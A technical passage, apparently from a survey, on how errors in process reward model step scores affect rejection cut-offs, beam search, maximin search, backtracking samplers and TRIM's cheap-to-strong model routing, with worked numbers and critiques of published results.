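False rejects add little computation in this design. Solutions to MATH500 problems had 18 steps on average. If the PRM falsely rejected each correct step with an independent probability of 5%, it would reject at least one step in 60% of correct 18-step solutions, but the target model would rewrite only about one step per solution on average.

The best cut-off varied between model combinations. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks, with model sizes in billions of parameters:

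| Models | Draft / target / PRM | Target alone | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.5 / 7 / 7 | 65.3 | 65.5 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 65.4 |
| Mathematics | 7 / 72 / 7 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | 1.5 / 72 / 1.5 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 71.8 |
| General | 1.5 / 7 / 7 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 58.3 | 59.5 |

When the draft model and PRM were both small and the target was very large, accuracy kept rising as the threshold increased to 0.9, where it only equalled the target's own. This is expected when the target's steps are much better than the draft's. The general-purpose models did best at a threshold of 0.6. Much of that result comes from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy fell from 66.3% at 0.6 to 56.1% at 0.9. The small model with majority voting scored 67.2% on these questions and the target alone scored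 57.4%, so a higher threshold probably replaced the better model's steps with the worse model's.

Liao and colleagues recommend 0.7 as a default and report further gains from tuning the cut-off for each benchmark. For the general-purpose models, tuning raises the average from 59.4% to 62.1%, but some of this gain is luck because each tuned figure is the best of four results on the test questions themselves. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) analyses a related problem in choosing cut-offs for data processing with language models. If a developer picks the lowest cut-off that appears to meet a precision target on a sample, the chance that it actually misses the target grows with the number of candidates tried. The paper proposes accepting a cut-off only if nearly all the stricter ones also appear to meet the target, so that a single lucky estimate is less likely to decide the result.

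### Setting a rejection rate

A developer can decide what share of steps to reject and derive the cut-off from the scores, instead of choosing a cut-off directly. Xiong and colleagues do this in a system where a generator scores its own steps using a small trained add-on to the same model. If a step's score is below the cut-off, the generator discards the step and tries again from the same prefix. It can make up to eight attempts at each position and reject up to 12 steps per problem.

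They set the cut-off at the 17.8th percentile of the model's scores for its own steps on development problems, to match the rejection rate in a run where an oracle decided which steps to reject. They kept this cut-off fixed while they trained the scorer further and tested the system. In the tests, the system rejected 21.0% of steps. Some drift is unsurprising, since both the scorer and the problems had changed.

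With Qwen3-14B as the generator, a single attempt was right on 54.5% of problems, averaged over five contest benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues then varied the target rate and recalculated the cut-off each time:

| Target rejection rate | Accuracy | Tokens relative to a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 60.3% | 1.07 |
| 10.0% | 61.0% | 1.10 |
| 12.5% | 62.1% | 1.14 |
| 15.0% | 63.2% | 1.17 |
| 17.8% | 64.6% | 1.21 |
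| 22.0% | 64.6% | 1.27 |
| 30.0% | 64.7% | 1.37 |

Accuracy levels off at 17.8% while token use keeps rising, probably because few steps are harmful. In a separate measurement across three generators, only 6.0% to 11.5% of candidate steps had a clearly lower chance of success than the best candidate from the same prefix. Once the system rejects most of these, stricter cut-offs mostly swap adequate steps for other adequate ones. That wastes tokens but does little harm, so setting the rejection rate somewhat too high is safer than setting it too low.

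The gain depends on which steps the system rejects, not just how many. When Xiong and colleagues rejected steps at random, accuracy stayed at 54.5% and the system used 1.14 times the tokens of a single attempt.

A target rejection rate also has to suit the difficulty of the problems. If only 2% of steps are wrong, a system that rejects 17.8% of all steps will be mistaken in at least 89% of its rejections, however good its scores are. Xiong and colleagues kept the cut-off fixed after calibration, which at least lets the rejection rate fall on easy problems and rise on hard ones.

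### What moving the cut-off can repair

Moving the cut-off can fully correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores. If an increasing function $g$ turns every score $r$ into $g(r)$, then

$$r \ge \theta \quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(r) \ge g(\theta),$$

so the new cut-off $g(\theta)$ accepts exactly the same steps as $\theta$ did before. This covers uniform shifts, rescaling and temperature scaling. For example, a temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.8 into 0.667, and a system that moves its cut-off to 0.667 behaves as before. A target rejection rate makes this adjustment without any labels, provided the developer recalculates the cut-off from the new scores.

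Confident errors are different because they rank wrong steps above right ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, a cut-off of 0.8 caught 80 of the 100 wrong steps and flagged 45 of the 900 right ones. Suppose the 20 missed steps contain a kind of mistake that the PRM doesn't detect, and all score 0.97, while 405 right steps score between 0.8 and 0.97 and the other 450 score higher. Raising the cut-off to just above 0.97 catches the last 20 errors but also flags the 405 right steps, about 20 for each extra error caught. Only 18% of all flags would then be correct.

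Liu and colleagues' results contain errors of this kind. At a cut-off of 0.9, the PRM flagged a step after the first error in 4.5% of the failed solutions and no step in another 2.7%. The first wrong step scored at least 0.9 in all these cases, so the cut-off missed at least 7.2% of first errors.

Scores can also separate good steps from bad ones well overall but be poor at comparing alternative steps from the same prefix. If they mostly reflect how hard a problem is, a cut-off will reject nearly every step on hard problems and accept nearly every step on easy ones. The overall AUROC may be high, but retrying a rejected step helps little because the replacements score low too. Xiong and colleagues therefore trained their scorer partly on pairs of steps that followed the same prefix. Without this part of the training, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.5%.

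Extra information can help where moving the cut-off cannot. For instance, a developer who knows that a PRM is overconfident about computer code can set a stricter cut-off for code than for mathematics. A more general approach is to use BetaPRM's uncertainty estimates. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, adaptive sampling guided by these estimates reached an average accuracy of 37.6% over four benchmarks with one of the base models. Sampling guided by an ordinary PRM and an uncertainty measure calculated from its score alone reached 35.5% and used more tokens. The two PRMs were trained differently, so the uncertainty estimates may not account for the whole gap.

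BetaPRM's uncertainty estimates hardly helped it find wrong steps with a single cut-off. It did only about as well as the ordinary PRM, even though its scores in that test included a penalty for uncertainty. Uncertainty can be a reason to trust a score less, but the step may still be right.

### Using a cut-off in a new setting

A cut-off that works on one set of problems may be too strict or too lenient on another. Correct steps often score lower in hard problems than in easy ones, which is why Qwen's PRM flagged flawless olympiad-level solutions much more often than flawless grade-school ones. The share of wrong steps also differs between problem sets, which changes the fraction of flags that are correct even if the PRM's error rates stay the same. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) follows the ProcessBench procedure of choosing each model's cut-off on GSM8K, the grade-school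 part of the benchmark. This makes comparisons between models fair, but the chosen cut-off may not be the best one for olympiad problems.

Changing the generator can cause similar trouble, because a PRM may recognise one model's typical mistakes more easily than another's. Liu and colleagues checked their cut-off of 0.8 on 300 failed solutions from the model they were training. They compared the PRM's flags with the first errors identified by OpenAI's o1, which was given the correct answers. The PRM flagged the same step in 60.3% of cases, an earlier one in 25.0% and a later one in 9.3%, much like the ProcessBench results. This supports using the cut-off on that generator, although o1 can also misplace errors. The solutions came from the first three passes through the training data, and the generator's mistakes could change later.

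Step length also matters. Xiong and colleagues normally allowed up to 2,048 tokens per step. When they reduced the limit to 512 and kept the target rejection rate at 17.8%, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 54.4%, no better than a single attempt. A limit of 1,024 worked as well as 2,048. A developer who splits solutions into shorter steps therefore cannot assume that the old threshold, or even the old rejection rate, will still work.

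Scores from different models may not be comparable. Liao and colleagues also tried their method on general instructions, using an outcome reward model with unbounded scores. A cut-off of 0.7 had no special meaning on that scale, so they used 0. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* instead applies its cut-off to the change in score from one step to the next. Even with the same PRM, changing the number format can round different scores near 1 to the same value, so a very strict cut-off can no longer separate them.

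Faults in the scoring software can be harder to correct. If unmasked left padding distorts the scores of only the shorter solutions in each batch, a cut-off that suits those solutions will be wrong for the longest one. Recalculating the cut-off to restore the old rejection rate could hide the fault, because the total would look normal while the system rejected too many steps in some solutions and too few in others.

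## Beam search with imperfect step scores

Beam search compares prefixes with one another instead of with a fixed cut-off, so raising all the scores equally has no effect on it. Random errors do more damage because the search keeps the highest-scoring prefixes at every step and discards the rest, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose $n$ prefixes have the same true quality $\mu$, and the PRM scores prefix $i$ at $\mu+\varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The prefix with the highest score is then the one with the largest error.

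If $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, then all $n$ fall below $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the largest one, and its mean is

$$e_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. On average, the winner's score is too high by $e_n$ standard deviations:

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
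|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overrating of the winner, in units of $\sigma$ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

If 16 prefixes each have a true quality of 0.6 and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring prefix scores 0.78 on average, but its true quality is 0.6.

Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true qualities are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, the winner scores $e_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above the average candidate. A share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is real, and the rest is error. With $\tau=\sigma=0.1$ and 16 candidates, the winner leads by 0.25, and half of that is real. Adding candidates increases both parts, so the winner gets better on average even as its score becomes more exaggerated. A wider search is therefore harmful only if there is a problem besides overrating, such as a PRM that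 gives its highest scores disproportionately to bad prefixes.

### When a wider beam stops helping

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the beam width from this effect. A beam of width $k$ holds $k$ prefixes, and the generator writes $k$ continuations of each. The scorer ranks these $n=k^2$ candidates, and the search keeps the top $k$. At $k=1$ the generator writes a single solution without any selection.

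Their model has one right candidate, whose quality is $\Delta$ higher than that of the $n-1$ wrong ones. The best-scoring wrong candidate benefits from the luck of being the highest of many, which is worth about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. The right candidate is a single draw and gets no such bonus. It stays ahead on average if $\Delta>\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$, which rearranges to

$$n<\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \hat k=\lfloor\sqrt{\hat n}\rfloor .$$

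If the quality gap equals the noise, $\hat n$ is 2.6 and the greatest useful width is 1. The greatest useful width is 4 if the gap is 2.33 times the noise, and 9 if the gap is three times the noise. Because the greatest useful width rises steeply, Dalal and colleagues advise developers to improve the scorer before widening the beam.

The paper describes $\hat n$ as the point beyond which search makes results worse, but its model doesn't establish this. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that the limit is conservative, because the beam keeps $k$ candidates and several of them may be right. With 16 candidates and a gap of 2.33, exactly at the limit, the right candidate still comes first about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice.

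The model also assumes exactly one correct candidate, however large the pool. If a constant share of candidates is correct instead, then with this kind of noise a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct. A larger pool has a higher top score on average, so widening the search can only improve the top candidate's chance of being correct. A real decline must come from something outside the model, such as errors that similar candidates share.

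The experiments used MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including mathematics, medicine and logic. Dalal and colleagues compared two scorers. One was Math-Shepherd's PRM. The other was the generator's own perplexity, a measure of how improbable it finds a text, with lower perplexity counting as better. The table gives average accuracy over three runs:

| Generator | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
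|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Wider search was worthwhile for all three generators with the PRM, but for none with perplexity. Accuracy fell for Llama and Mistral when perplexity guided the search, though the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 and 2.7 points, so the declines could partly be chance. If they are real, perplexity was worse than pure noise, because selecting at random would leave accuracy flat, as perplexity did for Qwen.

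The results are also not a test of the formula, because Dalal and colleagues measured neither $\Delta$ nor $\sigma$ and inferred the limits for both scorers from the accuracies. With the PRM, accuracy was still highest at width 4, the widest beam they had the compute to run. At that width, one run on one subject took about a week on a single A100 graphics processor.

To see how selection fails, Dalal and colleagues examined Mistral's perplexity-guided search on high-school biology questions. In one case, the search dropped the right path, which scored −3.0496, for a wrong one that scored −3.0405. The top two candidates were within 0.1 of each other in 44% of 2,770 selections, which the researchers treat as a warning that the scorer can't support a wider beam. A small margin is only a rough warning, though, because two equally good continuations would also score nearly the same. They also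 suggest comparing accuracy at widths 1 and 2 on a small validation set, which is more informative. Developers could also set the width for each problem from calibrated success probabilities, as with the sampling budgets described earlier.

### How one bad selection loses the solution

A beam search that wrongly rejects a step may permanently lose the right answer, while a stepwise system that does so usually wastes one rewrite. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how this risk builds up over a solution. They call a prefix viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. A beam of width $w$ loses all its viable prefixes when at least $w$ non-viable ones outscore the best of them.

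For example, suppose there are 12 non-viable prefixes, each with an independent 10% chance of outscoring the best viable one. A search that keeps only the top prefix goes wrong with probability $1-0.9^{12}=72\%$. One that keeps four goes wrong only if four or more of the 12 come out ahead, which happens 2.6% of the time. But if the same risk recurs at each of 20 steps, the chance of losing every viable prefix is

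$$1-0.974^{20}=41\%.$$

More accurate scores later cannot undo the loss, because the search no longer has the discarded partial solutions to score. Joo and Klabjan also assume that scores are noisiest early in a solution, when the answer is still far off. If so, the first selections, which rule out the most, would use the least reliable scores. Best-of-N selects only once, among finished solutions, though false accepts limit its accuracy too.

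The example assumes that scoring errors are more independent than they are. Four continuations of one prefix share the same earlier steps, so if the PRM missed a mistake in those steps, it may overrate all four, and they can fill the beam. It will probably miss the mistake at the next step as well. However, a prefix with a mistake can still be viable, because the generator sometimes recovers.

### Maximin search

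Joo and Klabjan's remedy keeps the beam from filling up with similar prefixes. Let $s_i$ be the score of prefix $i$, and let $q_i$ be 1 if the search keeps it and 0 otherwise. $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of two prefixes in the PRM's internal representation, from 1 for identical prefixes to near 0 for very different ones. The search keeps the $m$ prefixes that maximise

$$\sum_i q_i s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j K_{ij}} .$$

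The second term is the largest total error the kept scores could contain if similar prefixes have similar errors and $B$ bounds the size of the error pattern. The search therefore maximises the worst-case total score, so Joo and Klabjan call it maximin search.

Suppose maximin search can keep two prefixes and $B=0.5$. Two nearly identical prefixes score 0.90 and 0.88. All four similarities are close to 1, so the square root of their sum is about 2 and the pair's value is $1.78-1.00=0.78$. A third, unrelated prefix scores 0.70. Pairing it with the first reduces the square root to about 1.41, giving a value of $1.60-0.71=0.89$. Maximin search therefore keeps this mixed pair, whereas ordinary beam search would keep the two similar prefixes because they have the highest scores.

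The method sets $B$ according to how much the step scores vary within each solution. To avoid checking every combination, it builds a good set greedily and then tries swaps. This adds less than 0.3% to the running time and requires no further training.

Joo and Klabjan tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from Skywork and two small generators. The MATH-500 accuracies, with budgets of 16 and 64 solutions, were:

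| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | Phi-3.5-mini, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 75.2% | 76.8% | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| Step-level beam search | 72.4% | 76.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Maximin search | 76.8% | 78.8% | 63.8% | 70.2% |

Ordinary beam search did worse than best-of-N in three of the four settings, while maximin search beat both in all four. It beat beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points. The paper's headline improvement of 17% to 35% is relative and also covers AIME, where starting accuracies were very low. For example, an increase from 8.9% to 16.7% on AIME 2024 is only two or three more problems out of 30.

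In a separate test on 100 MATH-500 problems, Joo and Klabjan added independent normal noise to the PRM's scores. At a noise level of 1.0, beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. At 3.0, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%.

These losses are relative to the accuracy without noise, for which the paper gives two values for beam search, 76% and 71%. If each result comes from one run on 100 problems, accuracies must be whole percentages, and only 71% fits: falls to 62% and 59% give the reported losses of 12.7% and 16.9%. By the same arithmetic, maximin search's losses fit a starting accuracy of 74%, not the 79% in the text. At a noise level of 1.0, beam search therefore probably solved nine fewer problems than without noise, and maximin search one fewer. The difference is clear but comes from a small sample.

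The added errors were also independent, whereas maximin search is meant to guard against errors that similar prefixes share. The method may have held up because noise makes the step scores vary more, which raises $B$ and makes the choice depend more on diversity and less on scores. The benchmark results are better evidence for the method's theory because the errors there were the PRM's own.

### Backtracking with a guarantee

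Maximin search reduces the chance of losing a viable prefix, but it can't recover one that has been lost. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that can delete steps it has already accepted, and proves that it works under certain conditions.

Their aim is to sample solutions rather than find the one with the highest score. In the simplest case, they want a random draw from the right solutions the generator might write, with each as likely relative to the others as it was before. If $V(x)$ is the exact success probability of prefix $x$, one pass is enough. The sampler picks each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the success probability of the resulting prefix. In practice it has only an estimate $\hat V$, which Rohatgi and colleagues first assume is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$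 of the truth:

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\le\frac{\hat V(x)}{V(x)}\le 1+\varepsilon .$$

Even small errors of this kind can add up. In one of their examples, a generator writes $H$ letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and a response is correct if it contains no c. The estimates are exact except after an a, where they are too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. The sampler should choose a and b equally often, but it chooses a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$, which is 52.4% for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

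In a response of 100 letters, this produces 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, a shift of about half a standard deviation. In a response of 10,000 letters, it produces 5,238 instead of 5,000, a shift of nearly five standard deviations. The excess grows in proportion to the response length $H$, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt H$, so the shift measured in standard deviations grows in proportion to $\sqrt H$. Every response is still right, but long ones look very different from the right responses the generator would have written by itself.

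The new method, VGB, moves both forwards and backwards. From prefix $x$, it gives each possible next step $s$ and the deletion of the last step these weights:

$$\text{add } s:\;\; P(s\mid x)\,\hat V(x,s), \qquad\qquad \text{delete the last step}:\;\; \hat V(x).$$

It then stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires, and otherwise picks a move with probability proportional to the move's weight. The success probability of a prefix is the average of its continuations' success probabilities, so with exact estimates the weights for adding a step sum to the weight for deleting one, and the two directions are equally likely. But if the verifier gives $x$ a score of 0.8 and its continuations average 0.2, the chance that a move is a deletion is $0.8/(0.8+0.2)=80\%$. Low scores on later steps thus make the algorithm more likely to delete an earlier step that scored high. This helps when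 a verifier's scores drop only some steps after a mistake, as those of Qwen's PRM sometimes did in Liu and colleagues' test of cut-offs.

In the long run, the method moves from a prefix to its extension as often as it moves back, so the time it spends at each complete solution is proportional to the generator's probability for that solution times its final score. Errors in the intermediate scores cancel out of these proportions, though they affect how quickly the method reaches them. If the final score is exact, for example because a program can check the answer, the distribution of solutions is also correct.

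Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, with an exact final check and intermediate scores within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, the number of moves per run grows roughly as $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$. A run may stop at an unfinished solution, so the method may need up to about $H$ runs, or around $H^3$ moves in total. For a 20-step solution ($H = 20$), that is 8,000 moves before counting constants. A second proof requires a limit only on the average error over correct solutions, rather than on every individual error, and doesn't need the final check. Its running time grows as $H^5$, and it guarantees only that most correct solutions keep a reasonable chance of appearing, not that their exact proportions are preserved.

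These conditions are hard to meet with the PRMs described earlier. A score of 0.9 for a prefix with a success probability of 0.05 is too high by a factor of 18, and $18^4$ is about 105,000. Low average error in the usual sense is not enough, because a verifier that always outputs zero can achieve it on a very hard problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a bound on absolute error is insufficient in general, and that a bound on average relative error over the generator's ordinary output is also insufficient, since correct solutions may be rare in that output.

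They also show that beam search can fail with exact scores. In a version of their example with 20 binary choices, starting with 1 guarantees a reward of 0.002, while starting with 0 gives a reward of 1 if the last ten choices are all 0, and nothing otherwise. The score after starting with 0 is only 0.001, because it is the average reward when the generator makes the remaining choices at random, without guidance from the search. Even a beam of 512 prefixes therefore drops every prefix that starts with 0 by the tenth choice. Their sampler starts with 0 a third of the time and then uses the scores to reach the full reward.

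The experiments with VGB covered artificial tasks and short texts rather than mathematical reasoning. In one, a small language model had to complete bracket sequences that were rare in its training data. No tested setting of two standard methods was both more accurate and more varied than VGB. In another, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than one-pass sampling did, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, but was no better at matching the distribution of object types in the tests. Most of the gains required extra computation. The version tested stopped at the first complete solution, a shortcut that the proofs don't cover.

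### Returning to discarded prefixes

Tran and colleagues apply backtracking to mathematics problems with an ordinary PRM. Their search keeps the text and scores of earlier prefixes as well as those in the current beam. Each round adds a fixed number of new prefixes, so the number stored grows linearly rather than exponentially.

If the search ranked the whole pool by score, it would never return to a prefix it had passed over. The prefixes it just selected stay in the pool and still outrank those it passed over, so the next selection can include only the selected prefixes and their new continuations. Subpool selection, one of the team's two methods, avoids this by ranking only a random share of the pool, equal to the pool's average PRM score. If the average is 0.7, each prefix has a 30% chance of being left out of a round, so lower-scoring prefixes are sometimes selected. Inflated scores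 make this rarer, but that may matter little. On MATH500, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% when the team fixed the share at values from 10% to 90%.

Their other method, Power Backtrack SMC, samples at random from both old and new prefixes, favouring those with high scores. Tran and colleagues prove that with enough samples it converges to a distribution defined by the PRM's own scores. Unlike the VGB proofs, this one gives no guarantee against errors in those scores.

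The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over four problem sets:

| Method | Solutions or new prefixes per round | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 32 | 52.6% | 24,900 |
| Beam search | 32 | 52.1% | 35,300 |
| Ranking the whole pool | 8 | 51.6% | 18,500 |
| Subpool selection | 8 | 54.7% | 16,300 |
| Power SMC without backtracking | 16 | 51.1% | 17,400 |
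| Power Backtrack SMC | 8 | 53.8% | 17,300 |

Subpool selection was more accurate than beam search and used less than half as many tokens. Comparing it with ranking the whole pool is fairer, because the two methods differ only in the random subpool. Subpool selection gained 3.1 points in that comparison. However, two of the four sets have 40 and 30 problems, and the gain on MATH500 was only 0.7 points.

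A generator normally saves its intermediate calculations for the text it is extending, but this search saves them only for current prefixes, so it must redo them when it returns to an old one. As a result, it takes about 10% longer than beam search for the same number of tokens. With 8 prefixes per round instead of 32, it was still about 2.5 times as fast.

### What each remedy can repair

All these methods change the search but not the scores. No experiment compares them directly, and the generators, PRMs and budgets differ too much to rank them by their published results. However, they suit different scoring errors.

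Maximin search needs the least compute and is best suited to cases where the PRM overrates a group of similar prefixes. But similar prefixes can differ in correctness, so the method may discard the only correct one as redundant if it differs from another by a single number.

Subpool selection can recover a correct prefix that the PRM has underrated, but only by chance, because it never revises a score. An overrated prefix therefore keeps its high rank even after all its continuations have scored badly. VGB uses those low scores to move away from such a prefix, but it needs many more moves.

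If the PRM misses a mistake and gives high scores to every later step, no low score triggers backtracking. Maximin search may keep a sound alternative until the end, but the flawed solution may still receive the higher PRM score when the finished solutions are compared. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, at least one of 32 independent solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right for 67.0% of problems on average, compared with 54.7% for subpool selection, which suggests how much accuracy is still missing. A program that can check final answers would close much of that gap, because it supplies information that the step scores lack.

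## Threshold and learned routing under corrupted scores

The search methods above all use scores according to fixed rules, but a policy can also learn from experience how far to trust its scores. *TRIM*, a paper on stepwise routing from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, gave both kinds of policy the same left-padded scores. The learned policy performed far better, but the experiment supports a narrower claim about robustness than the paper makes.

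### Paying a stronger model for single steps

In the main experiments, the cheap model is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the strong one is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores the steps. The cheap model writes a step, which ends at a blank line. The policy then keeps the step or has the strong model write a replacement from the same prefix. Either way, the cheap model writes the next step. Reward-guided speculative decoding works in much the same way but is designed mainly for speed, while *TRIM* seeks to maximize accuracy with a limited amount of strong-model text.

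Returning control to the weaker model after each rewrite takes fewer tokens than letting the strong model finish the solution. To recover 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models on MATH-500, routing needed 25% of the tokens the strong model would write alone when control was returned, and 39% when the strong model finished the solution. A few rewrites are usually enough. With a cut-off of 0.1, routing solved 30 MATH-500 problems that the weaker model had failed, 19 of them with one rewrite and 8 with two.

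The cost measure counts only the tokens the strong model writes. It leaves out the work done by the cheap model and the PRM, as well as the strong model's reading of the cheap model's text. The team argues that the strong model can read while the cheap one writes, so reading adds little delay. In a test with open models on two H100 GPUs, routing with a fixed cut-off took 6.2 to 12.1 seconds per problem, depending on the cut-off, compared with 17.1 seconds for the 32-billion-parameter strong model alone.

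Reading a token still takes 10% to 15% as much computation as writing one. *TRIM* suggests adding a fifth to the reported computation to account for this. That is too little when the strong model writes only a small part of the solution, because it has to read the rest. If it writes 17% and reads the other 83%, reading adds 8 to 12 percentage points. The total is then 25% to 30% of the computation the strong model would use on its own, not the 20% that *TRIM*'s adjustment gives. The correction is similar for every stepwise policy and hardly affects comparisons between them.

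### Measuring what the rewrites buy

Both of the paper's main measures start from the share of the accuracy gap that a policy recovers. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, this share is

$$g = \frac{a-a_{\text{cheap}}}{a_{\text{strong}}-a_{\text{cheap}}}.$$

On OlympiadBench, the published results imply accuracies of about 28% for the weaker model and 46% for the stronger one, so a routing policy that reaches 37% closes half the gap between them.

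The cost–performance threshold (CPT) is the smallest cost at which a policy recovers a given share of the gap, expressed here as a percentage of the tokens the strong model would write alone. A lower CPT is better. For example, a CPT(95%) of 25% means that the policy recovers 95% of the gap with a quarter of the strong model's tokens.

The other measure, ΔIBC, comes from *AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system that routes whole questions. IBC stands for incremental benefit per cost, the accuracy gained over the cheap model divided by the extra cost. ΔIBC compares this with the benefit per cost of always using the strong model. If a policy uses a share $c$ of the strong model's tokens, the definition reduces to

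$$\Delta_{\text{IBC}} = \frac{g}{c}-1.$$

Recovering half the accuracy gap between the two models with 10% of the tokens gives a ΔIBC of $0.5/0.1-1=4$. Sending a random half of all problems to the strong model recovers about half the gap with half the tokens, which gives 0. The project page for *TRIM* therefore describes ΔIBC as a gain over a random router. The published figure is an average over 100 equally spaced accuracy levels between those of the two models.

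Ratios of ΔIBC values exaggerate token savings. The paper reports that its simplest policy is five times as cost-efficient as the best earlier method on MATH-500, based on ΔIBC values of 4.75 and 0.95. But the simplest policy needs 25% of the strong model's tokens to recover 95% of the gap, while the earlier method needs 54%, just over twice as many.

### A fixed cut-off and a trained network

TRIM-Thr, the simplest policy, has the strong model rewrite a step whenever the step's score is below a cut-off $k$. Raising $k$ leads to more rewrites. Varying $k$ traces a curve of accuracy against cost, and each CPT value is a point on that curve.

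TRIM-Thr uses only the latest score, so it treats a step that scores 0.3 the same way whatever the earlier scores were. If all the earlier steps scored above 0.95, the solution was probably sound until now, and one rewrite may save it. If an earlier step scored 0.05, the solution may already be beyond repair, in which case a rewrite would waste money.

TRIM-Agg can treat them differently. It is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units, and it receives four numbers at each step:

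- the current step's score
- the lowest score of any earlier step
- the length of the current step in tokens
- the step's position in the solution.

The length indicates how much compute a rewrite would take. The four-number version trained much faster than a version that takes the whole sequence of scores and lengths as input, and it performed about as well.

The network learns by proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method that changes a policy in small, controlled steps. During training, it routes a solution from start to finish and then receives the reward

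$$R-\lambda\times(\text{tokens written by the strong model}),$$

where $R$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The constant $\lambda$ is the price of a token. On AIME, the team used prices from 0.00008 to 0.0003. At the higher price, a 100-token rewrite costs 0.03, so it pays only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than three percentage points. Each price produces a separate policy, and together these policies trace the cost curve.

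Because the reward comes only at the end of each solution, the network needs many solutions to learn which rewrites changed the outcome. This is hardest when tokens are expensive and the policy rarely calls the strong model.

### Scores as evidence about a hidden state

Another approach, which Aggarwal and colleagues applied to whole questions, is to model the scoring errors explicitly. A small model answers a question and then judges its own answer several times, and the score is the share of "correct" verdicts. They regard this score as noisy and poorly calibrated, so the router treats it as evidence rather than as a probability. With two models, the system sorts questions into those the small model can solve, those only the large one can solve, and those neither can solve. It learns how often each score occurs in each group and escalates a question only if the expected gain is worth the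 price. A simple cut-off would also escalate the questions neither model can solve, because they tend to have low scores too.

TRIM-POMDP extends this idea to a sequence of steps. Its name refers to a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of decisions in which the true situation is hidden and each observation gives only imperfect evidence about it. Here the situation is one of three states:

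| Hidden state | If the policy keeps the step | If the strong model rewrites it |
|---|---|---|
| All steps so far are right | The solution stays sound | It stays sound if the new step is right, but the tokens were unnecessary |
| An earlier step is wrong | The solution is lost | The solution is still lost |
| Only the current step is wrong | The solution is lost | It is sound again if the new step is right |

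The policy keeps a probability for each state and updates all three when a new score arrives. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the accepted steps are all right, and the cheap model gets its next step right eight times out of nine. Before the PRM scores that step, the probabilities are 0.8 that everything is right, 0.1 that an earlier step is wrong, and 0.1 that only the new step is wrong. The PRM then gives a low score. By Bayes' rule, the policy multiplies each probability by the chance of such a low score in that state and divides by the total, 0.19:

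| Hidden state | Before the score | Chance of such a low score | Product | After the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps so far are right | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| An earlier step is wrong | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Only the current step is wrong | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

The low score makes a new error much more likely, but the most likely explanation is still that every step is right and the PRM's score is wrong.

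A rewrite may still be worthwhile. Suppose the strong model's steps are right 95% of the time, and a solution that is correct so far reaches the right answer 70% of the time. Keeping the step leads to a right answer with probability $0.42\times0.7=29\%$. A rewrite can succeed in both states where the earlier steps are right, so its probability of success is $0.79\times0.95\times0.7=52\%$. The gain of 23 points far exceeds the three-point penalty for a rewrite.

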